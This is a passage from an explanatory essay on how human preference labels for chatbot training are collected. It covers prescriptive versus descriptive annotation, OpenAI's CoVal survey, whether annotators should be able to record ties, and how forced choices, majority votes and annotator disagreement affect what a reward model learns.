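Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

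Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when people always agree, was 0.20 for the group giving personal views, 0.15 for the group with the short definition, and 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines. Members of the short-definition group tended to disagree about the same posts as the personal-views group, so they had apparently used their own views despite the instruction to apply a definition.

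These annotators classified single posts rather than comparing chatbot answers, so the numbers may not apply to RLHF. Still, the third group's results are a reason to be wary of one-line rules. "Avoid taking a position on controversial topics" is closer in length to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines, and it doesn't define "controversial". The examples in the Model Spec give annotators more help in reaching the same label. High agreement would show only that annotators applied the same rule, whether or not the rule was good.

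Prescriptive labels suit a developer who wants one predictable behaviour. Disagreement between annotators is useful during the project because it points to a mistake or unclear guidelines, both of which the developer can fix. But no set of guidelines covers every case, and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. The developer also can't use the labels to learn what people think of an issue such as euthanasia, since supporters and opponents should give the same ones.

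Descriptive labels can show which questions divide people and who is on each side, but they need far more annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on a single item takes dozens of people, if not hundreds, and cite a study that recruited 641 annotators for only 15 examples. Real differences in belief are also hard to distinguish from careless answers. Using a majority vote to pick one winner discards the disagreement that the labels were meant to record.

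### A survey of 1,000 people

OpenAI also collected descriptive data for *Collective alignment* (2025), recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI wrote prompts whose ideal answer might be subjective and released the results as CoVal, a dataset of 1,078 prompts and 18,384 individual assessments.

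Each prompt had four answers, most of them generated to represent different realistic opinions. Participants first marked any answer they found unacceptable, because it was unsafe or extremely poor, and explained why. Then they ranked the four answers by personal preference, and again by what would be best for the world. Both rankings allowed ties, so participants didn't have to state a preference they didn't have. They also reported whether they thought the prompt had a single correct answer, and wrote criteria for judging replies to it.

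One prompt is about whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A weighs the environment, health, animal welfare and culture, and concludes that the decision is personal. B defends the individual's freedom to choose, C argues for keeping beef as part of cultural heritage, and D says people should definitely stop because cows are sentient. Fourteen participants ranked these answers. By personal preference, seven put A first, five put B first, one put C first, and one tied A and B for first. When they ranked the answers with the world in mind instead, the number who put A first or joint first rose from eight to 11.

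Several of these people objected to answers that told others what to eat, though nobody had instructed them to prefer balance. A rule in favour of balance may therefore match what many users already want. But nine of the 14 marked D unacceptable and only four marked C unacceptable, though both take a side. D's more absolute tone may explain the gap, or people may notice bias more readily when they disagree with it. One prompt isn't enough to separate these explanations.

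Another prompt, on whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, shows why descriptive labels are hard to interpret. One participant ranked an answer first for explaining that immigrants apply for jobs and provide the necessary documents, but the answer mentions neither. The participant probably misread it, but the ranking alone looks like a political opinion.

Participants also disagreed about which questions were contested. In 47% of assessments, they thought the correct answer depended on a person's values or culture, but in 29% they thought there was a single correct answer. In the rest, they were unsure or thought it depended on something else. Some of the 29% may be right, since the prompts also covered safety topics. Even so, a rule for "controversial topics" will produce inconsistent labels if annotators have to decide for themselves which topics those are.

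OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on objectivity, fairness, and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

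The 80% figure is encouraging for OpenAI, but it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. The dataset also averages only about 17 assessments per prompt, from people who aren't a representative sample of any country.

OpenAI used the survey's descriptive data to revise its prescriptive rules. It focused on preferences that participants shared, adopted some of the resulting proposals, and deferred or rejected others. It left disagreement among participants for future research, and accepts that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

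### Whose values are in the rule?

Replacing annotators' opinions with a rule gives more power to whoever writes the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode can leave out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. The Verge raised this problem about the 2023 guidelines, using the example of climate change, where a vocal minority rejects the scientific consensus. Someone has to decide whether the chatbot should describe that minority's claims as a controversial viewpoint or correct them as misinformation, and The Verge questioned whether that should be OpenAI.

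Presenting both sides of euthanasia is also a position, because it treats the question as one on which reasonable people can differ. People who consider euthanasia murder don't accept that, and neither do people who consider a ban on it a violation of human rights. OpenAI's exception for fundamental rights doesn't resolve the dispute, because the two groups disagree about which rights are fundamental. Giving views attention in proportion to their acceptance also ties the correct answer to current opinion. In a society where most people accepted slavery, the same rule could have produced a favourable account of it, unless the people writing the exceptions already recognised slavery as a violation of fundamental rights.

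OpenAI concedes that the principle may be controversial, since the assistant may stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong. It replies that an AI assistant ought to "assist humanity, not to shape it". This is a good reason not to have a chatbot campaign for its developer's opinions, but a less convincing argument that balance has no influence. Telling hundreds of millions of people that a question is open may affect what they think about it, and OpenAI already accepts that refusing to discuss a topic can favour the status quo.

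OpenAI also notes that users can ask for another viewpoint, but many presumably never will, and OpenAI itself describes a model's defaults as powerful. It has therefore sought outside input on those defaults. In its 2023 post, it argued that setting all the rules alone would break its commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power". It later offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding AI rules democratically (*Democratic inputs to AI*), and then ran the survey behind CoVal. These efforts give the public some influence, though OpenAI still chose the survey's prompts and decided which proposals to adopt.

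The best argument for a written rule is that people can read it and object. OpenAI makes this case for the Model Spec, and Röttger and colleagues make it for prescriptive guidelines in general. Labels based on personal opinion also contain values, but those values depend on whom the project hired, and critics have no text to quote. This argument applies only to published rules. In 2023 OpenAI shared only a portion of its guidelines, so outsiders could not check the rest of its instructions to reviewers.

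## Why not let annotators say they have no preference?

A tie button would let annotators say that two answers follow a developer's rules equally well. One reason to leave it out is that the standard loss for training the reward model, $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, needs a winner's score and a loser's score, and a tie has no winner or loser. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) point out in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that conventional preference datasets require one answer in every pair to win.

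Some researchers suspect that forcing a choice hides many ties. In one pair from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program they are looking for. Ten reward models that another team trained on this data scored the two answers only 0.0027 points apart on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the chosen answer a 50.07% chance of being preferred.

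However, a gap near zero doesn't prove a tie. In another of their examples, the user asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. One answer lists themes and scholarly interpretations, while the other rambles about homelessness. Few readers would call these answers equal, but the average gap is again about zero, possibly because the models' predictions were uncertain.

The loss function is also easy to work around. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues treated a tie as a 50% preference for each option. Fifty years earlier, the statisticians Rao and Kupper had published a version of the Bradley-Terry model that accepts ties. A developer can instead drop the ties and use the standard loss on the remaining comparisons, as the InstructGPT team did.

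### How often annotators choose a tie

Dropping ties looks wasteful because preference data is expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. If annotators mark a fifth of the pairs as ties and the developer drops them, it has paid about $100,000 for pairs it doesn't train on.

Annotators who can say they have no preference might realistically do so in about a fifth of their judgements. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course compared 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two people judging each pair. They expressed no preference in 20% of their judgements. The share probably depends on how closely matched the answers are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), an analysis of human votes on chatbots, reports that ties are concentrated in comparisons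 between models that people prefer about equally often.

Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect labels on answers from the model they are training, or from a closely related one. Two such answers are probably more alike than answers from two unrelated chatbots, so developers may see many ties.

Annotators often disagree about which pairs are ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev's two annotators gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs. Agreement rises to 81% if a tie counts as compatible with any preference, so in about 22% of pairs exactly one annotator chose a tie. Since ties made up 20% of all judgements, both annotators must have chosen a tie in about 9% of pairs, compared with 4% if they had assigned ties at random. Whether a pair is judged a tie therefore depends partly on the pair, but also a good deal on the annotator.

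### How much a close call is worth

Whether a forced label is worth paying for depends on how often annotators pick the better answer. If either answer is equally likely to be better before anyone looks, and the annotator picks the better one with probability $p$, the label carries

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which it is. A label that is always right carries one bit, and a coin toss carries none. At 60% accuracy,

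$$I(0.6) = 1 - 0.442 - 0.529 \approx 0.03$$

and at 90%,

$$I(0.9) = 1 - 0.137 - 0.332 \approx 0.53$$

The 90% label therefore carries about 18 times as much information. If the developer pays by the comparison, it pays the same for both.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a formula that leads to a similar conclusion. To have a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgements, where $\delta$ is the distance of the true preference rate from 50%. For a 60% preference that is about 263 judgements, and for a 90% preference about 16. The paper applies this to comparisons between whole models, but the arithmetic is the same for a single pair of answers. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, far fewer than 263. A reward model can still learn from weak labels by combining them across thousands of similar pairs, provided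 the errors aren't all in the same direction.

Developers rarely know how accurate their annotators are, because they have no independent record of which answer is better. They can measure how often annotators agree, but this differs from accuracy. If two annotators each pick the better answer 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on only 52% of pairs. At 90% accuracy, they agree on 82%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 84%, or 0.36 bits of information per label.

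This conversion fails when annotators make the same mistakes, because two people who are both misled by a confident tone will agree on the wrong answer. It also fails for agreement rates that include ties. For example, independent annotators in *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models recreate scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, agreed on 59.1% of the comparisons they shared, but they often recorded ties.

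The calculation assumes that one of the answers is better. Suppose 60% of annotators choose an answer that argues for legalising euthanasia over one that argues against it. Treating that 60% as accuracy would mean that the other 40% made a mistake, when they may have reported their own views correctly and would choose the same answer again. A label on this pair measures the annotator's preference. If the developer hired a representative group, the label also gives 0.03 bits of information about which answer most people prefer, but no information about whether euthanasia should be legal.

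### Is a tie button an invitation to be lazy?

Another worry is that annotators will click "tie" to avoid reading two long answers. Survey researchers have had a similar argument for decades about "no opinion" and "don't know" options.

The best-known case against such options comes from Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*. They suspected that the options encourage satisficing, doing just enough to get through the survey instead of working out what one thinks. In nine experiments from three household surveys, they found that people with low cognitive skills, measured by education, were the most likely to choose the options. Offering them also reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many survey organisations now leave the options out.

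The opposing argument goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who wrote in 1964 that many people have no real attitude on the issues pollsters ask about and answer more or less at random. If he was right, the extra answers gained by removing "don't know" don't reflect real opinions.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the two views on 4,810 Americans in an online panel. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed policies on eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax, and gave a random half a "don't know" option. If people choose "don't know" out of laziness, removing it should add real opinions and leave the balance of support roughly unchanged. If they choose it because they have no opinion, removing it should add guesses and pull the balance towards 50–50.

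Both theories were partly right. Removing the "don't know" option made little difference on prominent issues. On some other issues it changed measured support, generally by one to three percentage points, and it mattered most for people who knew little about politics. People who had the option but still gave an opinion were also more confident in that opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien quote a respondent who answered "don't know" about the estate tax, then got the same question without that option and called the second answer "forced and therefore invalid".

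A figure of one to three points is less reassuring for preference data than for polls. A pollster puts the same question to thousands of people, so random guesses for and against largely cancel out. A developer often has only one or a few labels for each pair, so a bad guess stays in the data. The survey result is most worrying for pairs like the number theory question, where an annotator lacks the knowledge to choose, and least worrying for the pet question, on which most people have a view.

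People can also use a "don't know" option to hide their opinions. Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by Adam Berinsky, who found that some people used it to avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration. Annotators judging answers on a sensitive topic could use a tie button in the same way, particularly if they think their employer will read the labels.

Removing the tie button doesn't make a lazy annotator work harder. Someone who doesn't want to read two answers can click A or B at random, which takes no longer than clicking "tie". A supervisor will quickly notice an annotator who calls everything a tie, but a random clicker produces normal-looking data and gets about half of the easy pairs right. A developer can catch random clickers by mixing in pairs with an obvious winner, and that works with or without a tie button. The WebGPT team, which removed its flag for bad questions,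 didn't report a test of whether the remaining labels improved.

### Guesses that beat chance

One argument for forcing a choice is that people can be right more often than they realise. In the 1880s, Peirce and Jastrow tested this on themselves in *On Small Differences in Sensation*. One of them rested a finger against a scale holding a kilogram. The other either added a small weight and then removed it, or started with it on, removed it and put it back. A shuffled pack of cards determined the order, and the person at the scale had to say which order had been used.

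He also rated his confidence from 0 to 3. Zero meant he had no preference for either reply, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". With weights of 15, 30 or 60 grams, Peirce gave 706 replies at zero confidence and got 62% of them right. Jastrow gave 1,123 and got 70% right. With weights of 5, 10 or 20 grams, Jastrow had zero confidence in 93% of his replies, but 67% of those were right.

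These figures can also show how much information would have been lost if each man had pressed a tie button whenever his confidence was zero. The table applies the formula above to three policies, treating the observed success rates as the true ones. All amounts are in bits.

| Series | Replies | Zero confidence | Forced choice, no confidence recorded | Ties dropped | Forced choice, guesses marked |
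|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15–60 g | 1,125 | 706 | 140 | 166 | 194 |
| Jastrow, 15–60 g | 1,975 | 1,123 | 444 | 376 | 506 |
| Jastrow, 5–20 g | 1,675 | 1,560 | 158 | 48 | 174 |

For Peirce, a plain forced choice is worse than discarding his guesses, because mixing 706 weak replies with 419 good ones makes it impossible to tell which to trust, and this loses more information than the guesses add. His 706 guesses together carry about 28 bits, roughly the same as the 35 replies he was most confident about. Jastrow guessed better, so discarding his guesses would lose information, and with the smallest weights it would lose most of the information.

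Marking the guesses necessarily does best in every row, because the developer can always ignore the marks. A developer who wants the signal in close calls should therefore ask for a choice and separately ask whether it was a guess. Lambert's eight-point scale partly does this, since a 4 or a 5 shows that the pair was close, but it helps only if the developer keeps the grades in training.

In *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a model that isolates sounds in recordings, raters scored two outputs separately and also said which they preferred, as a tie-breaker. Adding the tie-breaker increased agreement and widened the average gap between the scores by about 0.15 points. The full procedure took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a simple comparison. The higher agreement is encouraging, but raters who have to break a tie may also agree because they rely on the same superficial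 cue.

Other psychologists think forced guesses distort the results. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* that undecided people tend to favour either the first or the second option when they guess. A researcher who sees only the choices can't separate this habit from what people perceived. In the paper's simulations, allowing a third response for indecision gave more accurate estimates. Early psychologists routinely offered one, and the practice died out only when signal detection theory, a newer account of how people make such judgements, became popular. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the 19th century, split undecided replies equally between the two options, much as Christiano and colleagues did with their ties.

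An annotator who habitually favours one position would seem to prefer whichever answer appears there. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the first answer more often, by 43% to 37%. But they also gave those answers higher marks when rating each separately, so the first answers were probably better on average. Randomising the order would stop such a habit from favouring one model over another, but it wouldn't make any single guess more informative.

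It isn't clear that people are ever completely undecided. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compares García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model, in which people sometimes have no leaning and guess, with one in which they always have at least a slight leaning. The second model fitted 18 of 19 groups of responses better, and all 19 when the researchers simplified the first model. This supports Peirce and Jastrow, who thought that people can lean one way without noticing. But the second model also includes a bias towards one response, so a forced choice can still mislead.

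### An experiment with and without the option

The most direct test of the two formats, reported in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023), used pictures of dots. The researchers recruited 254 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed answers from the 235 who passed checks for carelessness. Each person saw 40 pairs in which they had to say which picture had more dots, guessing if necessary, and another 40 in which they could also answer "not sure". One picture in each pair had 300 dots, and the other had between 302 and 340.

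People used "not sure" in 931 of 9,332 answers, or 10%. Without that option, they gave 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones, which suggests that about 65% of the forced guesses were right. That is close to Peirce and Jastrow's results, although the dot patterns differed between the two formats. By the formula above, forcing a choice yielded only about 3% more information in total than dropping the "not sure" answers.

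Jenadeleh and colleagues split the "not sure" answers evenly between right and wrong, as Fechner had. When participants could say "not sure", the rank correlation between the share of correct answers and the true number of dots was 0.87, compared with 0.83 without the option. A standard curve relating dots to accuracy also fitted the data better, but the estimate of how many extra dots people need to notice a difference was slightly less precise. Participants rated the task as a little less mentally demanding with the option, at a median of 75 out of 100 compared with 77.5, but their overall workload scores didn't differ significantly.

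The dot results don't settle which format is better, and they come from a task with a correct answer, which a comparison of chatbot answers may not have. A picture with 320 dots has more dots than one with 300, whatever anybody thinks. A slight preference for one of two poems about a goldfish could come from a real difference in quality, or from its length or layout. If two proofs are equally clear, there is no difference in clarity for an annotator to sense. The one comparable result from chatbot training is not very promising, since Llama 2's reward model did little better than guessing on pairs in the lowest preference grade.

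### Better, even if neither is good

Another defence of comparisons, from Lambert, is that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. If two answers to a medical question are both mistaken, the one that recommends seeing a doctor may still be better, and preferring it teaches the model something useful that a verdict of "both bad" would not.

This is a good reason to compare answers instead of marking them right or wrong, but it doesn't justify removing the tie button. An annotator with a tie button can still choose the less harmful of two bad answers, and will presumably press it only when neither seems better. The argument also doesn't apply to the necklace question, where each answer is better in a different way.

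Developers may also overestimate how much easier it is to compare answers than to rate them. The best evidence that comparison is easier again comes from images. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), people who saw a compressed and an uncompressed image side by side picked the uncompressed one as better 66.8% of the time, and a rating scale was significantly worse at revealing the difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage for chatbot answers. Their annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same answers in pairs. Agreement on which answer was better, measured by a weighted kappa that corrects for chance, was 0.38 when the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings and 0.40 when annotators compared answers directly.

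Their experiment is close to one that would settle the argument about tie buttons, because the same people judged the same answers in two formats. But both formats allowed ties, since annotators could choose neither answer in one and give the two equal ratings in the other. No published study appears to have given annotators the same pairs of chatbot answers with and without a tie option. Liu and colleagues wanted human labels with ties for their training experiments, but found such data scarce and new labels expensive, so they used language models to label the ties instead.

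## What does a reward model learn from forced choices?

No experiment has directly tested the effect of forced choices, so researchers have to infer it largely from theory. The effect depends on what annotators do when they see no difference between two answers. If they pick at random, the reward model tends to underestimate how much better one answer is than another. If most of them use the same cue, such as length, the reward model learns to reward that cue.

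### Ties broken at random

Because the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, Liu and colleagues use Rao and Kupper's extension of it, which adds one parameter, θ:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}$$

When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A larger θ makes ties more common. For two answers with equal scores, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), or 50% when θ is 3.

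If Δ is the preference strength, $r_A - r_B$, the chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(Δ − ln θ). It is as if each annotator forms an impression of the difference between the answers, which varies randomly around Δ, and calls a tie unless that impression exceeds ln θ in either direction. When θ is 3, the threshold is about 1.1 points.

Suppose θ is 3 and A is one point better than B. About 48% of annotators will prefer A, 42% will call a tie and 11% will prefer B. If there is no tie button and everyone who would have pressed it flips a coin instead, half of the ties go to each answer, so A wins 68% of the time and B wins 32%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 68% into a preference strength of 0.77, although the true strength is 1.

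Liu and colleagues prove the general result. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a reward model trained on these forced labels learns the strength

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\left(\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}\right)$$

As in the example, the proof adds half the probability of a tie to the probability that A wins, then finds the score gap at which Bradley-Terry gives the same probability. The logarithm always has the opposite sign to Δ, so random tie-breaking makes every gap look smaller. The error can't exceed ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 points when θ is 3.

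The better answer still gets the higher score, so random tie-breaking doesn't by itself teach the reward model to prefer worse answers. But the gap between the scores, Δ, affects the next stage of training. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds that the chatbot writes A rather than B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 0.77 multiplies them by 2.2.

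Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, so they count for less than they should. When θ is 3, very small gaps shrink by 25%, a gap of three points by 15% and a gap of five points by 10%. A developer can't correct this with a smaller β, because that would scale every gap by the same factor.

### How large is the error?

A θ of 3 is probably too high for typical preference data. The table shows what happens to a pair with a true strength of 1 as ties become more common.

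| θ | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B | Strength learned after coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 1.00 |
| 1.67 | 62% | 20% | 18% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 48% | 42% | 11% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 35% | 58% | 7% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 21% | 75% | 4% | 0.36 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators expressed no preference in 20% of their judgements. If people call a tie that often on a pair with a strength of 1, settling the ties by coin flip would lower that strength to 0.94, an error most developers could tolerate. The 20% is an average over pairs of very different strengths, so it doesn't determine θ. The error would be larger for closely matched answers.

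Hidden ties may be even rarer. Liu and colleagues asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, whether the two answers in each pair of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. Dsouza and Kovatchev's pairs came from the same data, so either people use a tie button for many pairs that a language model would not call equal, or the two models answered "yes" too rarely. If the models' counts are right, random choices between equally good answers can have had little effect on reward models trained on this data.

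The argument that the error is substantial relies on score gaps. Another team trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, and the gap, averaged over the ten models, was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that the error can be a considerable fraction of a gap in that range. How large a fraction depends on θ, which can't be measured directly from data collected without a tie option.

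They also ran a simulation with a scoring function they had invented, so they knew the true scores. They generated labels with the Rao-Kupper formula and broke ties at random. Then they trained one reward model to treat every label as a real win, and another that had access to the ties. The first model's gaps were further from the truth than the second's, by 0.02 points when θ was 2 and 0.04 points when it was 10. For a true strength of 1, the theorem predicts errors of 0.10 and 0.64. The simulated differences may be smaller because the true gaps were small, or because both models made larger errors of other kinds. The simulation confirms the direction of the error, but doesn't show that it is big enough to worry about.

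### Do annotators really flip coins?

Liu and colleagues state that they assume annotators who see a tie choose each answer half the time, and the theorem depends entirely on this assumption. Suppose instead that an annotator whose impression falls below the threshold still leans slightly towards one answer, and follows that leaning when the tie button is removed. The chance of choosing A is then σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward model learns a strength of 1 and the forced choice causes no error.

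People don't need to be very good at guessing for the error to disappear. In the example with θ at 3, it disappears if about 62% of the ties go to the better answer. Peirce got 62% of his zero-confidence guesses about weights right, and Jastrow did better. In the experiment with pictures of dots, people guessed right about 65% of the time, which would give a learned strength of 1.07, slightly more than the true one. But those tasks had correct answers. Nobody knows whether annotators who see no difference between two replies about a gold or silver necklace tend to pick one that can meaningfully be called better.

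Letting annotators record ties doesn't remove the error either, unless the developer changes how the reward model uses them. Labelling each tie as 50%, as Christiano and colleagues did, has the same effect as coin flips when averaged over many labels, so the reward model again learns 0.77. If the developer drops the ties, as the InstructGPT team did, only the 48% of labels favouring one answer and the 11% favouring the other remain, and the reward model learns 1.47. Recording ties can therefore leave the estimate as far from the true strength as forcing a choice does, or further. To recover the true strength, the developer needs a loss function that gives ties their own probability, as the Rao-Kupper formula does.

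The 50% label has an advantage over a coin flip when labels are scarce. Suppose four annotators judge two equally good answers by flipping coins. They split two against two only 37.5% of the time. Otherwise, one answer wins by at least three to one, and the best estimate of the reward gap from those four labels alone would be 1.1 points or more. With a single annotator, one answer always wins. Coin flips average out only across many similar pairs, while four ties entered as 50% labels are enough to give an estimated gap of zero.

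### Ties broken by a cue

Random errors don't consistently favour one kind of answer, but biased choices do. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators who have to choose between two equally good answers pick the longer one 80% of the time. The odds in favour of the longer answer are then four to one, so the reward model learns a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39 points, between two answers that deserve the same score. More labels won't correct this gap and will only make the model's estimate of it more precise.

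The cue also distorts the scores of answers that differ. Take the earlier example, with θ at 3 and A one point better, but suppose the 42% who see a tie choose the longer answer 80% of the time. The reward model learns a strength of 1.44 if A is the longer answer and 0.23 if A is the shorter one. If A is shorter and only half a point better, the reward model scores B 0.2 points higher, a reversal that coin flips could never cause. A shorter answer would have to be about 0.73 points better to get the same score as the longer one.

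Length can also distort comparisons because each answer has only one score. Suppose annotators compare three equally good answers, of 100, 200 and 400 words, and choose the longer one 80% of the time in every pair. Bradley-Terry can't reproduce this pattern because it multiplies the odds. If each answer beat the next shortest at four to one, the 400-word answer would have to beat the 100-word one at 16 to one. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit puts each answer 0.97 points above the next shortest. The reward model then predicts that people choose the 400-word answer over the 100-word one 87% of the time, rather than 80%.

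A tie button would reduce a reward model's preference for length if annotators use length only when they have no other basis for choosing. If they believe that longer answers are better, they'll choose the longer answer even when they can call a tie. A preference for length is therefore poor evidence that forced choices caused it. The same is true of a preference for confident tone or neat layout, which some annotators will count as real advantages.

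### Majority votes

Many projects ask several people to judge a pair and keep only the majority's choice. This can exaggerate a preference even if nobody sees a tie. Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer defending legal euthanasia and 40% prefer one opposing it. A reward model trained on individual labels learns a strength of 0.41. If groups of five annotators vote on many such pairs, the majority favours the first answer about 68% of the time, and the strength rises to 0.77. Groups of 25 would raise it to about 1.7.

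Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagree. If 60% of annotators can tell that the Sieve of Eratosthenes doesn't find generators and the rest guess wrong, a majority vote among five raises the label's accuracy from 60% to 68%, which is the purpose of voting. In the euthanasia case, nobody made a mistake, and the vote makes a modest difference in popularity look like a clearer difference in quality.

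Majority voting can more than offset the effect of coin flips. In the example where coin flips reduced a strength of 1 to 0.77, a majority vote among five annotators would raise it to about 1.47. A developer who knows only that annotators had no tie button therefore can't tell whether the reward model overestimates or underestimates the gap.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score pairs of responses that annotators disagree about. They needed each annotator's verdict, but the two datasets they used originally included only a combined verdict for each pair. The dataset creators supplied the individual verdicts, which Zhang and colleagues then released. The original release of HelpSteer2 also left out pairs with high disagreement, so reward models trained on it would not have learned from the most divisive pairs.

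MultiPref's annotators were 189 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. They could call a tie or prefer either answer slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators in the United States, recruited through the data company Scale AI, and three to five of them judged each of about 12,000 pairs of answers. They rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the two directly, and the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a bigger difference as a significant one.

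The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the verdicts were ties or slight preferences. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Forced choice can't explain these splits, because MultiPref's annotators had a tie button and HelpSteer2's could give two answers the same rating. A developer who adds a tie option should therefore still expect people to disagree about which answer is better in many pairs.

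To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well. The table gives the share of divided pairs that each cause applied to.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
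| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether a comparison of Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots needs headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" | 4% | 4% |
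| Comply or refuse | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to push back on a question with an offensive premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, or how much a mistake matters | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause. Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets. Disagreements about safety and about kinds of refusal appeared only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Most disagreement was about how to present an answer, and much less was about contested questions such as the one about the pet.

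### Is it taste or noise?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's individual tastes and should not be treated as random error. The list of causes supports this better than the percentages do. If four annotators each picked the better answer 84% of the time, the accuracy implied by InstructGPT's agreement rate, and erred independently, they would split on about half of all pairs. Random error could therefore produce at least as many splits as the 39% in MultiPref, although the comparison is rough because MultiPref also had ties and grades of preference.

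The researchers also inferred the causes from the pairs themselves, without asking the annotators. Verbosity is a sensible explanation for the necklace pair, for example, because the two answers differ in length, but the annotators may have had other reasons or chosen carelessly.

It would help to know whether people repeat their choices. Someone who prefers short answers should prefer the short necklace answer again next week. Dsouza and Kovatchev had annotators judge the same pairs in two ways, by rating each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. A single annotator's two verdicts matched 60% of the time, while two different people making direct comparisons agreed 59% of the time.

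On a stricter measure, which corrects for chance and treats opposite preferences as a larger disagreement than a preference and a tie, annotators agreed with themselves slightly more than with each other (0.50 compared with 0.40). The pairs that divided people also changed with the format. Only about a quarter of the pairs that were strongly disputed in one format were strongly disputed in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous in every format.

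The changes could come from the format rather than from inconsistent annotators, since rating an answer on its own may bring out different qualities. The annotators were also students who had deliberately vague instructions about what quality meant. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every disagreement in MultiPref reflects settled differences in taste. The distinction matters because a reward model should ignore noise as far as possible, but a developer may want it to represent real differences in taste.

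### What scores do divided pairs get?

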